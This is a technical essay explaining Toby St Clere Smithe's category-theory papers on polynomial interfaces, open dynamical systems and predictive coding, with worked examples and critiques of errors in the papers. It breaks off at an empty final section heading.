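# Toby St Clere Smithe on Polynomial Functors, Open Dynamical Systems and Adaptive Systems

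## The two papers and the idea of a polynomial interface

A polynomial functor, as some applied mathematicians now use the term, lists the outward configurations a system can take and the inputs it can receive in each. Toby St Clere Smithe uses polynomial functors in two papers to describe systems that sense, act and join into larger systems. *Polynomial Life* (2022) describes living and other adaptive systems by their boundaries and sketches how such systems perceive and act. *Open Dynamical Systems as Coalgebras for Polynomial Functors, with Application to Predictive Processing* (2022) supplies the theory of change over time that this sketch needs, and derives from it a circuit of the kind that neuroscientists have proposed for the cortex.

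*Polynomial Life* comes from the 2021 meeting of Applied Category Theory (ACT), a yearly conference, and the paper on dynamical systems comes from the 2022 meeting. The *Electronic Proceedings in Theoretical Computer Science* (EPTCS) published them in volumes 372 and 380, which St Clere Smithe (2024) dates to November 2022 and August 2023 in *Structured Active Inference (Extended Abstract)*. *Polynomial Life* is an extended abstract of work in progress, and St Clere Smithe defers the proofs of its main results to other papers.

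### Basic concepts

A category consists of objects and arrows between them, with a rule for following one arrow by another. Sets and functions, for example, are the objects and arrows of a category. A functor maps one category to another, taking objects to objects and arrows to arrows, and preserves the way arrows join end to end. This last property is useful to someone who builds models, because applying a functor to the parts and joining the results gives the same answer as joining the parts and applying it to the whole. St Clere Smithe trained in computational neuroscience at Oxford. In *Compositional Active Inference* (St Clere Smithe, 2021), a talk from May of that year, he recalls being dissatisfied with the mathematics of that field, where he could find no general account of how models relate or plug together.

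The papers model uncertainty with a probability monad, written P. This is a functor that takes each set X to the set PX of probability distributions over X, with two operations. One turns a point into the distribution that assigns it probability 1, and the other averages a distribution over distributions into a single distribution. The papers use the word "channel" for an arrow from X to PY. A channel returns a distribution over Y for each x in X, so it describes a process with a random outcome.

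Let X be the possible causes of what a system senses, and Y the possible observations. The prior is the system's distribution over X before an observation, and the posterior is the updated distribution given by Bayes' rule. Predictive coding is a theory of the brain in which higher areas send predictions to lower areas, which send back the prediction errors. In active inference, which extends this idea to behaviour, a system can bring its beliefs and sensations into line through perception, which revises its beliefs, or through action, which changes the world.

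### "Cyber Kittens" and its faults

St Clere Smithe's earlier attempt at a general theory was *Cyber Kittens, or Some First Steps Towards Categorical Cybernetics* (2021), a paper for the 2020 conference. It starts from the idea that living and adaptive systems resist disturbances that would make their existence unsustainable. To do so, they must sense their situation and respond to it. They have direct access only to sense data, not to its external causes, so the theory attributes to them a generative model, which consists of a prior over causes and a channel from causes to sense data. The paper describes such systems as players of statistical games, in which a way of predicting and updating beliefs earns a score that depends on the surroundings. A "cybernetic system" is such a game together with a physical process that realises good play.

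Every system in that paper has one set of inputs and one set of outputs, and neither changes while the system runs. This limits how the paper can treat action. In its active inference game, the system emits an action from a fixed space and the environment returns a sensation from a fixed space, but nothing in the formalism corresponds to a body. The environments are also stationary, meaning that the prior they supply and the way they respond do not change over time. St Clere Smithe left interacting systems to future work and conceded in the closing pages that the notion of dynamics was "substantially less elegant" than it could be.

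By the following summer, St Clere Smithe had a longer list of complaints. In *Polynomial Life and the Structure of Adaptive Systems*, the 12 July talk that presented the new work, St Clere Smithe (2021) objects that the earlier theory handled action and dynamics poorly, was general where it should have been specific, could not properly describe systems that interact, and had some technical faults. In the written version, he more bluntly calls the dynamics "ill-defined". His remedy starts from the observation that any active system has a boundary and acts by changing the shape of this boundary or coupling part of it to something else. He therefore needed a mathematics of boundaries that change shape.

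### Polynomial functors and wirings

David Spivak had already worked out a way to describe machines whose inputs, outputs and connections vary as they run, a property he calls mode-dependence. He and Joshua Tan had described such machines in 2017 with a purpose-built framework that he came to regard as fairly ad hoc. *Poly* (Spivak, 2020) replaces that framework with objects that category theorists already knew. The standard introduction is Niu and Spivak's textbook, *Polynomial Functors*. A draft (2023) has circulated freely online, and Cambridge University Press published the book (2025) online on 27 September 2025 and in print on 16 October.

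For a set A, write y^A for the functor that takes a set X to the set of all functions from A to X. A polynomial functor is a sum of such terms:

p = Σ y^{p[i]}, with i running over the set p(1).

The sum is a disjoint union, so an element of p(X) is a pair consisting of an index i and a function from p[i] to X. If X has one element, there is only one such function for each i, so p(1) can name the index set. Similarly, setting the variable of an ordinary polynomial to 1 gives the sum of its coefficients. When the polynomial represents an interface, each i in p(1) is a configuration of the system, and p[i] is the set of inputs available in that configuration. Spivak calls the configurations "positions" and the inputs "directions". St Clere Smithe states the definition for a wider class of spaces than sets, but sets are enough for the examples here.

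Niu and Spivak give the example of a coin jar with a slot. The jar accepts a penny, a nickel, a dime or a quarter when the slot is open, and nothing when it is closed. The interface is y^4 + 1, where the 1 stands for y^0, a configuration with no inputs.

A wiring from an interface p to an interface q (formally, a morphism of polynomials) connects an inner system to an outer boundary. Its forward part is a function f₁ from p(1) to q(1), which determines the outer configuration from the inner one. Its backward part gives, for each inner configuration i, a function from q[f₁(i)] to p[i], which turns an input at the outer boundary into an input for the inner system. Category theorists define a morphism of polynomials as a natural transformation, i.e. a consistent family of functions from p(X) to q(X), one for every set X. By the Yoneda lemma, each such family corresponds to exactly one pair of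 forward and backward parts.

Niu and Spivak wire the jar to an owner who may be needy, greedy or content. The forward function keeps the jar open when the owner is needy or greedy and closed when the owner is content. Under the backward function, a coin's effect depends on the owner's mood. A nickel leads a needy owner to save and a greedy one to ask for more, while a penny leads a needy owner to spend. The function needs no definition for a content owner, because no coin can arrive. A wiring from p to q also composes with one from q to r. The forward functions run in that order and the backward functions in reverse, so a signal at the outermost boundary passes inwards one layer at a time.

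### Tensor and sections

The tensor p ⊗ q places two systems side by side. Its configurations are pairs (i, j), one from each system, and its inputs at (i, j) are pairs from p[i] × q[j]:

p ⊗ q = Σ Σ y^{p[i] × q[j]}, with i running over p(1) and j over q(1).

The tensor of two polynomials multiplies their exponents because each system receives its own input. The ordinary product adds the exponents because an input goes to only one of the two systems. With p = 5y^4 and q = 6y^3, the tensor is 30y^12 and the ordinary product is 30y^7, so both have thirty joint configurations. The tensor alone creates no interaction between the systems, which has to come from a wiring out of it.

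The simplest outer boundary is y, which has one configuration and one input, so no information passes through it in either direction. The forward part of a wiring from p to y is trivial, and the backward part chooses one element of p[i] for each configuration i. This choice is a section of p. One can think of a section as a fixed environment that determines what the system receives in each configuration. The environment may respond differently to different configurations, but it has no memory and always gives the same response to the same configuration.

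The number of sections is the product of the numbers of inputs across all configurations, which for the coin jar is 4 × 0 = 0. No fixed environment can close off a system with that interface, because the closed configuration has no input to choose. A modeller who wants a system to keep running while it is cut off from the world should give the cut-off configuration one input that carries no information, by writing y in place of 1.

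### An eye and a lamp

An eye can be open or closed. It registers dark or bright when open and has one trivial input when closed, so its interface is y^2 + y. A lamp with a sensor shows on or off, and in either case it senses whether the eye is open or closed, so its interface is 2y^2.

Side by side they have four joint configurations. With the eye open there are 2 × 2 = 4 possible pairs of inputs, whether the lamp is on or off. With the eye closed there are 1 × 2 = 2. The tensor is

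(y^2 + y) ⊗ 2y^2 = 2y^4 + 2y^2.

To let each sense the other, and to shut out everything else, one wires this tensor to y. The wiring has to assign a pair of inputs to each joint configuration:

| Eye | Lamp | Input to the eye | Input to the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | on | bright | eye open |
| open | off | dark | eye open |
| closed | on | trivial | eye closed |
| closed | off | trivial | eye closed |

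This is one of 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64 possible wirings to y. The eye has two sections (always dark, always bright) and the lamp has four, so only eight of the 64 give the eye and the lamp separate fixed environments. In the others, at least one of them receives input that depends on what the other is doing. In the table's wiring, the lamp is a changeable environment for the eye, since an open eye receives bright at one moment and dark at another, which is impossible under any single section of the eye's own interface.

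To make the lamp visible to an outside observer, one keeps the table and changes the outer boundary from y to 2y, which has two configurations with one trivial input each. The forward part now passes on whether the lamp is on and drops the state of the eye. The pair has become a single system with its own interface, which can be wired into a larger system.

### What a fixed interface leaves out

A system with a fixed set A of inputs and a fixed set B of outputs has the interface By^A, a polynomial with a single kind of term. Ordinary wiring diagrams, whose connections never change, need only interfaces of this form. Spivak gives the example of a plant, such as a power plant or a car, that takes one input from outside and another from a controller, and sends its output both outside and back to the controller. The plant has the interface Cy^{AB}, the controller By^C, and the whole system Cy^A.

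One of his examples of changing connections is a company that switches suppliers. The company has the interface 2y^W, meaning that it has two configurations, one for each supplier, and receives a widget from the set W in both. Each supplier has the interface Wy, so it outputs a widget and takes no input. The wiring from all three to y sends the company the widget from whichever supplier its configuration selects. All three interfaces are still of the fixed kind, and only the connection varies.

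The eye example goes further, because the eye's set of inputs also varies. In the fixed form, its interface would be 2y^2, and a closed eye would still receive dark or bright. One could still model a closed eye by adding an internal rule that ignores light whenever the lid is down. The polynomial moves this fact about the body from the internal rules to the description of the boundary, where it constrains every wiring, but it doesn't make any new behaviour possible. The fixed form also causes a problem when an input is missing. In another of Spivak's examples, a person attaches one machine part to another. Because the receiving part has a fixed set of inputs, the model needs an invented default value for it to receive while its wire is unattached.

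St Clere Smithe's biological example is a hedgehog, which rolls into a ball to protect its soft underbelly and so blocks a whole class of possible signals, including harmful ones. He calls a polynomial p a phenotype, the set p(1) its morphology, and all the inputs across all its configurations its sensorium. A wiring from p ⊗ q to r describes how two bodies come to act as one. His examples are two people shaking hands and an enzyme binding to a protein. Shape can also be abstract. On his account, a person who joins a video conference has changed configuration. To act is to change configuration, which can alter what the system can sense next. This gives action a definite meaning that it lacked in "Cyber Kittens". Spivak (2022) uses the same reading with simpler examples in *Dynamic Interfaces and Arrangements*, a talk to the Active Inference Institute. Open eyes have a larger sensorium than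 closed ones, and a car's GPS stops receiving in a tunnel.

### Markov blankets

Writers on active inference already had a term for the boundary of an organism, "Markov blanket", but its meaning was in dispute. In a Bayesian network, a graph of variables whose arrows show direct dependence, a variable's Markov blanket is a particular set of nearby variables. Once their values are known, the remaining variables add no information about it. Some of these writers use the same term for the physical or functional edge of a living thing, which is a different and looser idea.

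St Clere Smithe connects this debate with polynomials in a short remark in *Polynomial Life*. He writes that "we believe" polynomials can make the looser idea of a Markov blanket precise where it differs from the Bayesian network meaning, but the remark includes no polynomial definition of a blanket and no theorem. His 2021 slides are just as brief. The May talk has "Think hedgehog, or 'Markov blanket'!", and the July talk replaces the hedgehog with an eyelid. Spivak put a question mark after the comparison in his own talk.

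The belief is plausible for the looser idea, because an interface such as y^2 + y states exactly what can cross a boundary and when. But the screening-off property concerns probabilities, and a polynomial contains none. It lists possible inputs without specifying which variables are independent of each other. Connecting the two would require putting a random process behind the interface and showing that its internal states are independent of the outside world given what passes through the boundary.

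## Open dynamical systems as coalgebras

A polynomial interface specifies what a system can output and receive, but not how the system changes over time. In *Open Dynamical Systems as Coalgebras for Polynomial Functors*, St Clere Smithe (2022) adds a description of this change by starting with systems that have no interface and then giving them one.

### From closed systems to open ones

A closed dynamical system consists of a set S of states and, for each amount of time t, a function F_t from S to S. Letting no time pass changes nothing, so F_0 is the identity. Running the system for time t and then for time s has the same effect as running it for s + t, so F_{s+t} = F_s ∘ F_t. Time can be any monoid T, meaning a set with an associative addition and a zero, such as the whole numbers or the real numbers. In whole-number time, F_t is the one-step function F_1 applied t times, so F_1 determines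 the whole system. In continuous time, the solutions of a differential equation dx/dt = f(x) give a closed system.

Definition 2.1 of the paper extends this to a system with an interface p. Such a system has a state space S and two maps:

- The output map takes an amount of time t and a state s, and returns a configuration out(t, s) in p(1).
- The update map takes t, s and an input a that is available in the configuration out(t, s), and returns a new state upd(t, s, a).

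The definition makes one further demand, which involves sections, the rules that pick one input for every configuration. Feeding the system's outputs through a section σ and back in as inputs gives the function

s ↦ upd(t, s, σ(out(t, s))),

which needs nothing more from outside. St Clere Smithe calls this the closure of the system by σ, and he requires it to be a closed dynamical system for every σ.

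In the paper's notation, the two maps form a wiring from Sy^S to [Ty, p]. The interface Sy^S belongs to a machine that shows its whole state and accepts any state as its next one. The bracket [q, r] is a polynomial whose configurations are the wirings from q to r. Each section of p turns the wiring into one from Sy^S to y^T, which must be a "comonoid homomorphism". This means that the state doesn't change when no time passes, and that running the system for one interval and then another gives the same result as running it for their sum. The trivial interface y has only one section, and there the definition reduces to that of a closed system.

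### Why one step makes a coalgebra

For a functor F, a coalgebra is a set S with a function from S to F(S). When F is a polynomial p, each element of p(S) pairs a configuration i with a function from p[i] to S. A function from S to p(S) therefore gives, for each state, the configuration the system shows and the next state for each possible input. This is equivalent to an output map and a one-step update map.

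The eye from the previous section has the interface y^2 + y. With two states, awake and asleep, p(S) has 2^2 + 2 = 6 elements, so there are 6^2 = 36 possible eyes. In one of them, the eye is open when awake, and it stays awake in bright light and falls asleep in the dark. When asleep, it is closed and wakes after one step. The lamp has the interface 2y^2 and two states, on and off, and it outputs its current state. It turns off when it senses an open eye and on when it senses a closed one.

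Wiring the two together as before gives a closed system with four states:

| State now | Eye receives | Lamp receives | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| awake, on | bright | eye open | awake, off |
| awake, off | dark | eye open | asleep, off |
| asleep, off | trivial | eye closed | awake, on |
| asleep, on | trivial | eye closed | awake, on |

The first three states form a cycle, and the fourth leads into it. The eye is awake for two steps and asleep for one, a pattern no fixed environment could produce. Under constant light it would stay awake, and under constant darkness it would alternate between waking and sleeping.

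### Rewiring, noise and randomness

A wiring from p to q turns any system on p into a system on q with the same states. The wiring's forward part is applied after the output map, and its backward part before the update map. If the outer boundary shows only the lamp, an observer of the cycle sees on, off, off, on, off, off. St Clere Smithe proves that the rewired system still satisfies Definition 2.1. Any section of the outer interface, passed back through the wiring, becomes a section of the inner one, so every closure of the rewired system is also a closure of the original.

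To make the updates random, he lets the update map return a probability distribution over states, using the probability monad P. A one-step system is then a function from S to p(PS), and its closures are Markov chains. If the awake eye falls asleep in the dark only half the time, then on average the pair spends two steps in (awake, off) and a full cycle takes four steps instead of three, and the lamp is on a quarter of the time. Other monads give other kinds of transition. St Clere Smithe also builds a category of polynomials in which the backward part of a wiring can be random, and sketches a proof that Definition 2.1, read in that category, gives the same stochastic systems.

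A random dynamical system keeps the noise separate from the rule that uses it. For the drowsy eye, the state could include an endless list of coin tosses, and each step would read and delete the first toss. Given the list, the eye is deterministic. Deleting a toss leaves the probabilities for the rest of the list unchanged, and the paper requires every noise source to have this property. The same scheme covers stochastic differential equations, where the noise is Brownian motion. St Clere Smithe also gives the noise source its own interface, but he had not yet found a concise definition for the resulting systems.

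### Systems with a hole

An operad is like a category whose arrows can start from several objects at once. Spivak's operad Org has polynomials as its objects, and an arrow from p₁, …, p_k to q is a coalgebra on the interface [p₁ ⊗ … ⊗ p_k, q]. Such a coalgebra outputs a wiring and takes as input the current configurations of the inner systems and whatever arrives from outside, so the connections can change in response to what passes through them. St Clere Smithe generalizes Spivak's version, which is deterministic and runs in discrete time, to any time monoid and any suitable monad.

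With a single inner interface p, he describes an arrow from p to q as "a q-shaped system with a p-shaped hole". The lamp can be seen as a room with a hole for an eye. The interface for such a room is

[y^2 + y, 2y] = 8y^2,

because there are eight wirings from the eye to a boundary that shows on or off, and the room's input is whether the eye is open or closed. When the lamp is on, the room outputs the wiring that shows on and sends bright to an open eye. When it is off, the wiring shows off and sends dark. Putting the eye in the hole recovers the pair from the table. Arrows of this kind compose, so the outer system can fill a hole in a larger one, and St Clere Smithe uses a variant of the construction for the layers of a predictive coding circuit.

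### A problem with longer intervals

The update map in Definition 2.1 takes a single input for the whole interval, however long. But in a feedback loop the output changes during the interval, so the input should change too.

The paper gives differential equations with inputs as an example of open systems. In the talk *Open dynamical systems as polynomial coalgebras*, St Clere Smithe (2022) solves such an equation separately for each fixed input and states that the result satisfies the condition on closures. Take dx/dt = a, with x as the output. For a fixed input a, the solution after time t is x + ta. Now close the system with the section a = −x. The closure sends x to x − tx = (1 − t)x. Starting from x = 1:

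- two steps of length 1 give 0, and then 0 again;
- one step of length 2 gives −1;
- the true feedback loop, dx/dt = −x, gives e^{−2}, or about 0.135.

A step of length s followed by a step of length t multiplies x by (1 − s)(1 − t), while a single step of length s + t multiplies it by 1 − s − t. The two factors differ by st, so the closure is not a closed dynamical system and the example does not satisfy the definition it is meant to illustrate.

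Discrete time has the same problem beyond the first step. The lamp is a one-bit register that shows its state and stores its latest input. In an environment that presents an open eye when the lamp is on and a closed eye when it is off, two single steps take the lamp from on to off and back to on. Holding the first input for a double step leaves it off. No other two-step update map would help, because the final state can depend on how the environment responds to the lamp in both of its states, and the map takes only one response as input. The paper's proof that one step determines a discrete-time system correctly iterates the closed system, but then equates the open update map for t steps with the map for one step, which doesn't follow.

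The difficulty also affects systems placed side by side. For example, suppose a counter shows its count and goes up by 1 at each step, and an accumulator adds its input to a running total and shows nothing. Each satisfies Definition 2.1 by itself, since the counter has no inputs to choose and every section of the accumulator's interface is a constant. If both start at 0 and the accumulator takes the count as its input, two single steps add 0 and then 1, for a total of 1, while one double step adds 0 twice, for a total of 0. The pair therefore fails the definition. Composition in the general-time version of Org relies on placing systems side by side in this way.

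The problem does not affect one-step coalgebras, provided that one closes the loop before iterating, as in the table above. This includes the predictive coding circuit, which the paper builds in discrete time. Differential equations with constant inputs are also unaffected. The general-time definitions of stochastic and random systems have the same problem, because they also supply one input per interval.

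The definition appears in this form in a draft from August 2021, St Clere Smithe's *Some Notions of (Open) Dynamical System on Polynomial Interfaces*, and again in chapter 6 of his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* (St Clere Smithe, 2023). The chapter repeats the definition, the discrete-time argument and the differential equation examples without repairing them, and uses the examples to bring a standard model of neural circuits into the framework. Later in the chapter, St Clere Smithe introduces differential systems, which describe a system by its rates of change, and integrates them to obtain dynamical systems. This suggests that the problem in continuous time could be fixed by substituting the feedback into the equation before solving it. If the equation is solved before the feedback is connected, the problem returns as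 long as the solved system must fit Definition 2.1.

### When two systems count as the same

Two systems can have different states and still look alike from outside. To compare them, St Clere Smithe gives each a starting distribution over its states, closes both with the same section, and looks at the probability of each configuration at each time. The systems are quasi-bisimilar if these probabilities agree for every section and every time. The relation comes in several strengths, depending on whether the probabilities must agree for some starting distributions or for all of them. For instance, when only the lamp is visible, the eye and lamp match a three-state clock that shows on, off, off, if both systems start at the right point. But the eye and lamp can also start in (asleep, on), which shows on twice in a row, and no state of the clock does this.

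Quasi-bisimilarity compares probabilities only one moment at a time, so it can hold between systems that behave differently over time. Suppose one machine tosses a fair coin at every step and shows the result, while another tosses once at the start and shows that result forever. Both show heads with probability 1/2 at every moment, so they are quasi-bisimilar, although an observer could soon tell them apart by watching successive results.

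The dynamical Bayes' rule builds on this relation. In the ordinary rule, p(x)p(y|x) = p(y)p(x|y), so one can build the joint distribution of causes and observations by starting with either. In the dynamical version, one system generates causes and a second turns causes into observations. A third system, which turns observations into causes, is the Bayesian inversion of the second if starting with causes and starting with observations give quasi-bisimilar results. St Clere Smithe defines this inversion but gives no example of one and no theorem about which systems have them. He considers even quasi-bisimilarity too strict for real systems, so he turns to approximate inference.

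### Comparing a model with the world

*A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) applies related ideas to a dispute about the brain. Some writers hold that the brain's generative model comes to mirror the structure of its environment. Others reply that a much simpler model can be good enough if it predicts what matters for action. The paper represents both the model and the environment as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which actions change a hidden state at random and the hidden state gives rise to random observations. As a coalgebra, a POMDP is a function from S to P(O) × P(S)^A, where O is the set of observations and A the set of actions. The paper then compares three ways for the model and the environment to be equivalent:

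| What is compared | Condition for equivalence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | Same observation probabilities, and same chances of moving to each class of equivalent states under each action | Too strict |
| Bayesian beliefs, revised after each observation | Same chances of moving to each class of equivalent beliefs under each action | Too loose |
| Distributions over hidden states, carried forward without revision | Same predicted observations, now and after every sequence of actions | Best fit |

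The first notion is too strict because it matches individual states of the model to individual states of the world, and a simplified model need not preserve that match. The second fails because its beliefs have no visible output, so nothing distinguishes one from another and all such systems are equivalent. The third requires only that the model and the world yield the same predictions, so a model with far fewer states can qualify.

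This third notion has the same weakness as quasi-bisimilarity. Suppose the world is the coin that lands once and shows the same face forever, while the model assumes a fresh toss each time. Before anyone looks, both predict heads with probability 1/2 at every future moment, so the third notion counts them as equivalent. After seeing heads once, an observer should expect heads again, but the model still assigns it probability 1/2. A theory of perception needs to exclude such a model, so the preferred notion may also be too loose. The paper covers only discrete probabilities and leaves out learning and the choice of actions. It describes the end point at which model and world match, but not how a brain would reach it.

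### Links to other theories of systems

St Clere Smithe wanted to connect his framework with three others. David Jaz Myers uses double categories, which have two kinds of arrow, to treat the wiring of systems together with the maps between them. Sophie Libkind studies machines that both share resources and pass signals, and John Baez and colleagues join open systems along common boundaries. St Clere Smithe also asks whether the general-time systems on a given interface form a topos, a category with its own internal logic, as the discrete-time ones do. Answering this first requires a definition that can handle feedback.

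Progress on these links has been slow. In the thesis, St Clere Smithe notes that his account is similar in form to Myers's and leaves the connection to future work. Libkind and Myers have since written *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025), but *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* cites it only as one of several theories of systems outside its scope.

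## From Bayesian inference to predictive coding circuits

Sense data reach a brain through several stages. An object scatters light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image triggers activity in nerve cells. The brain has to work back through these stages to infer the object. St Clere Smithe's derivation of predictive coding starts from a theorem about how to do this one stage at a time. He then picks an approximate method for a single stage and turns it into a dynamical system.

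### Bayesian lenses

In *Polynomial Life*, St Clere Smithe defines a Bayesian lens from X to Y as a pair of channels. The prediction channel c takes a cause in X to a distribution over observations in Y. The update channel c′ takes an observation to a distribution over causes, and it depends on the prior π because the same observation supports different conclusions under different priors. The lens is exact if c′ always returns the posterior given by Bayes' rule, written c†_π, and approximate otherwise.

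Now add a second lens, from Y to Z, with prediction channel d. Predictions run through c and then d. Updates run the other way, and the second stage needs a prior over Y, which it gets by passing π through c. With c•π for that predicted distribution, the rule is

(d • c)†_π = c†_π • d†_{c•π}.

St Clere Smithe first proved in 2020 that composing two exact lenses in this way gives the exact inversion of the whole chain, except perhaps on observations with probability zero.

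For example, write N(m, v) for the normal distribution with mean m and variance v. Let x have the prior N(0, 1), let y be x plus noise of variance 1, and let z be y plus more noise of variance 1. Suppose z = 3. The first stage gives y the prior N(0, 2). Inverting the second stage with this prior gives y a mean of 2 and a variance of 2/3. Inverting the first stage then gives x the distribution N(1, 2/3), the same result as treating z directly as x plus noise of variance 2. If the second stage had been inverted with the prior N(0, 1) instead, the means would have been 1.5 for y and 0.75 for x.

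### Statistical games and free energy

Exact posteriors are often too hard to compute, so one needs a way to score approximate ones. A statistical game is a Bayesian lens with a loss function that scores it in a context. The context consists of a prior and a "continuation", which maps the predicted distribution over observations to the distribution the world returns. For example, a continuation might always return y = 2, or it might return the prediction unchanged, which tests the lens on data from its own model. To compose two games, one composes their lenses and adds their losses, scoring each lens in its own local context. The second lens has the first one's prediction as its prior, and the first lens gets its observations from the second one's updates.

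A natural loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the approximate posterior q from the exact one. This divergence, D(q, p), is the average of log q(x) − log p(x) when x is drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. But computing it requires the exact posterior, which is what the system lacks. The free energy avoids this:

F(y) = E_{x∼q}[−log p(y|x)] + D(q, π).

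The first term penalises causes that predict y badly, and the second penalises a posterior that strays far from the prior. The same quantity equals

F(y) = D(q, exact posterior) − log p(y),

where p(y), the evidence, is the probability or density that the model assigned to y in advance.

In both *Polynomial Life* and the paper on dynamical systems, St Clere Smithe states that log p(y) is always negative and concludes that the free energy is an upper bound on the divergence. This holds for probabilities, but the models use densities, which can exceed 1. For example, the density of N(0, 0.01) at 0 is about 3.99, and its logarithm is about 1.38. If a model predicts that distribution and the observation is 0, the free energy is about 1.38 less than the divergence, so a low free energy doesn't guarantee an accurate posterior.

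The method still works because, for a fixed observation, log p(y) is the same for every q, so any q that minimises the free energy also minimises the divergence. Since the divergence is never negative, the free energy is still an upper bound on −log p(y). This bound matters when a system adjusts its model as well as its posterior.

### Approximate inference doctrines

A game defines a task but not a system that performs it. An approximate inference doctrine assigns a dynamical system to every game in some class. The doctrine has to be a functor, so joining the systems for the separate stages gives the system for the whole model with no new calculation, as St Clere Smithe notes in *Compositional Active Inference II* (2022).

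*Polynomial Life* lists several standard methods that St Clere Smithe expects to give doctrines, including Markov chain Monte Carlo and particle filtering. His reason is that functoriality "typically follows" from the theorem on composite inversions. But that theorem is about exact lenses, and these methods are approximate, so each would need its own proof. The Laplace doctrine is the only one the paper states as a theorem.

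### The Laplace doctrine

The Laplace doctrine applies when causes and observations are vectors of real numbers and all the distributions are Gaussian. Given a cause x, the channel γ gives a distribution over observations with mean μ_γ(x) and covariance Σ_γ. The prior has mean μ_π and covariance Σ_π. The approximate posterior is also Gaussian, and the method assumes that it is narrow.

The energy of a cause x, given an observation y, is

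E(x, y) = −log p(y|x) − log p(x).

The free energy is the average of the energy E under the posterior minus the posterior's entropy. For a narrow posterior, one can replace E by its second-order Taylor expansion around the posterior mean. The best covariance is then the inverse of the second derivative of E at the mean, and one finds the mean by lowering E.

Two errors drive this search. The sensory error, y − μ_γ(x), measures how far the observation is from the prediction, and the prior error, x − μ_π, measures how far the estimate is from what the system expected. Multiplying each by its inverse covariance, or "precision", gives the weighted errors η_γ and η_π, so a reliable signal counts for more than a noisy one. The gradient and the update are

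∂E/∂x = −(∂μ_γ/∂x)ᵀ η_γ + η_π

x ← x − λ ∂E/∂x,

where λ is a positive learning rate. The sensory error moves the estimate towards causes that predict y better, and the prior error pulls it back.

The first stage of the earlier chain has prior N(0, 1) and likelihood N(x, 1). If y = 2, the errors are 2 − x and x, so the gradient is 2x − 2. Starting from 0 with λ = 0.25, the mean goes 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, halving its distance to 1 at each step. The second derivative is 2, so the Laplace variance is 1/2. The limit of 1 and the variance of 1/2 are both exact, since the true posterior is N(1, 1/2). The mean converges for any λ strictly between 0 and 1, but at λ = 1 it alternates between 0 and 2.

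St Clere Smithe prints the energy with minus signs on its quadratic terms, which should be positive. For this example the correct energy is ½(2 − x)² + ½x² plus a constant. Gradient descent on the printed version would take the mean to 0, −0.5, −1.25 and on towards minus infinity, with a "variance" of −1/2. The circuit is unaffected because it uses the gradient on his next line, which has the right signs. That gradient assumes that the noise covariance is the same for every x, although his notation lets it vary.

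The method looks better in the Gaussian example than it does in general, because the prediction there is linear in x. If the predicted mean is instead x², with the same prior, noise and observation, the energy has two minima, near 1.22 and −1.22. The posterior then has two peaks, and a single Gaussian can follow only one of them. A system that starts at x = 0 stays there, because the gradient is zero. The second derivative at that point is −3, so the formula for the covariance gives an impossible value of −1/3.

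### The system that plays the game

St Clere Smithe specifies the resulting system in the paper on dynamical systems and, in more detail, in *Compositional Active Inference II*. In both versions, its inputs are a prior over causes and an observation.

| | Paper on dynamical systems | *Compositional Active Inference II* |
|---|---|---|
| State | An estimate x and a stored prediction y | An estimate x |
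| Output towards the senses | The stored y, a single point | The predicted distribution over Y |
| Output towards the causes | The estimate x, a single point | A Gaussian with mean x and the Laplace covariance |
| Update of x | A random draw from a Gaussian centred on the gradient step | The gradient step itself |

In the earlier version, the sequence 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 describes only the average behaviour. Each step halves the previous fluctuation and adds new noise of variance 1/2, so in the long run the estimate varies around 1 with variance 2/3, which is larger than the variance of the true posterior.

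Stacking two of the earlier systems causes a more serious problem. The first sends a single point towards the senses, and the composition rule turns this point into a distribution with zero variance, which the second uses as its prior. The second system then has to multiply by the inverse of that variance, which doesn't exist. St Clere Smithe acknowledges that his systems form only a "semi-(bi)category", which has composition but no identities. The single-point output explains this too, because an identity system would have to pass on a whole distribution. A functor has to send identities to identities, so the paper doesn't yet have a target for the functor it sketches, although he calls the lack of identities unproblematic for his purposes.

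*Compositional Active Inference II* removes both obstacles by letting a system output an entire Bayesian lens at each moment. The interface's configurations are Bayesian lenses, and its inputs are pairs of a prior and an observation. St Clere Smithe proposes calling systems on a more general version of this interface "cilia", because they "control optics" (lenses are one kind of optic), and his doctoral thesis uses the name. Stacks are still restricted, because a Gaussian prior passed through a curved prediction is generally no longer Gaussian, so the next layer can't apply the Laplace formulas to it without a further approximation.

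### Comparison with the cortex

St Clere Smithe wants to explain the cortical microcircuit described in "Canonical microcircuits for predictive coding" (Bastos et al., 2012), which proposes how the cells in a small patch of cortex could compute predictions and prediction errors. In his July 2021 talk, he showed a figure from that paper beside the theorem on composite inversions and remarked that the theorem "seems to match" what we see in the brain. The Laplace doctrine adds to the resemblance, because its wiring diagram has units for the two errors, units that weight them by precision, and a unit for the estimate, with predictions and corrections running in opposite directions.

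This comparison is based on mathematical derivation. Neither *Polynomial Life* nor the paper on dynamical systems contains a simulation or any neural data, and the latter uses the Laplace doctrine only to illustrate its framework. Computational neuroscientists had already written down the gradient equations, partly because they looked like plausible neural circuits, so deriving them again is not independent evidence about the brain. St Clere Smithe adds an account of how such circuits join, and he leaves the biological plausibility of the joined systems to future work.

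The fit with predictive coding circuits is also loosest where the layers connect. In St Clere Smithe's systems, the layer nearer the senses sends up its estimate instead of a prediction error, and the layer above computes the error. A neuroscientist could redraw the boundary to put the error units in the lower layer, but nothing in the lens pattern singles out that boundary.

### Learning the weights

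The Laplace doctrine improves an estimate while the prediction channel stays fixed. The Hebb-Laplace doctrine, also in *Compositional Active Inference II*, learns the channel as well. Its predictions have the form θh(x) plus Gaussian noise, where h turns internal activity into firing rates and θ is a matrix of connection weights. The weights join the estimate in the system's state. Gradient descent on the energy changes them by

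θ ← θ + λ η_γ h(x)ᵀ.

Each weight changes by the product of an error at one end of the connection and a firing rate at the other. This resembles Donald Hebb's rule that connections strengthen between cells that are active together. The weights usually have a lower learning rate than the estimate, so that activity can settle before they change.

The wrong sign in the energy makes the printed learning rule move θ in the wrong direction. St Clere Smithe differentiates the incorrect formula with respect to θ and prints the update with a minus. Suppose h(x) = 1, θ = 1, y = 2 and the noise has variance 1, so the error is 1. With λ = 0.1, the correct rule raises θ to 1.1 and reduces the error to 0.9, whereas the printed rule lowers θ to 0.9 and increases the error to 1.1.

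### Stacked layers and the thesis

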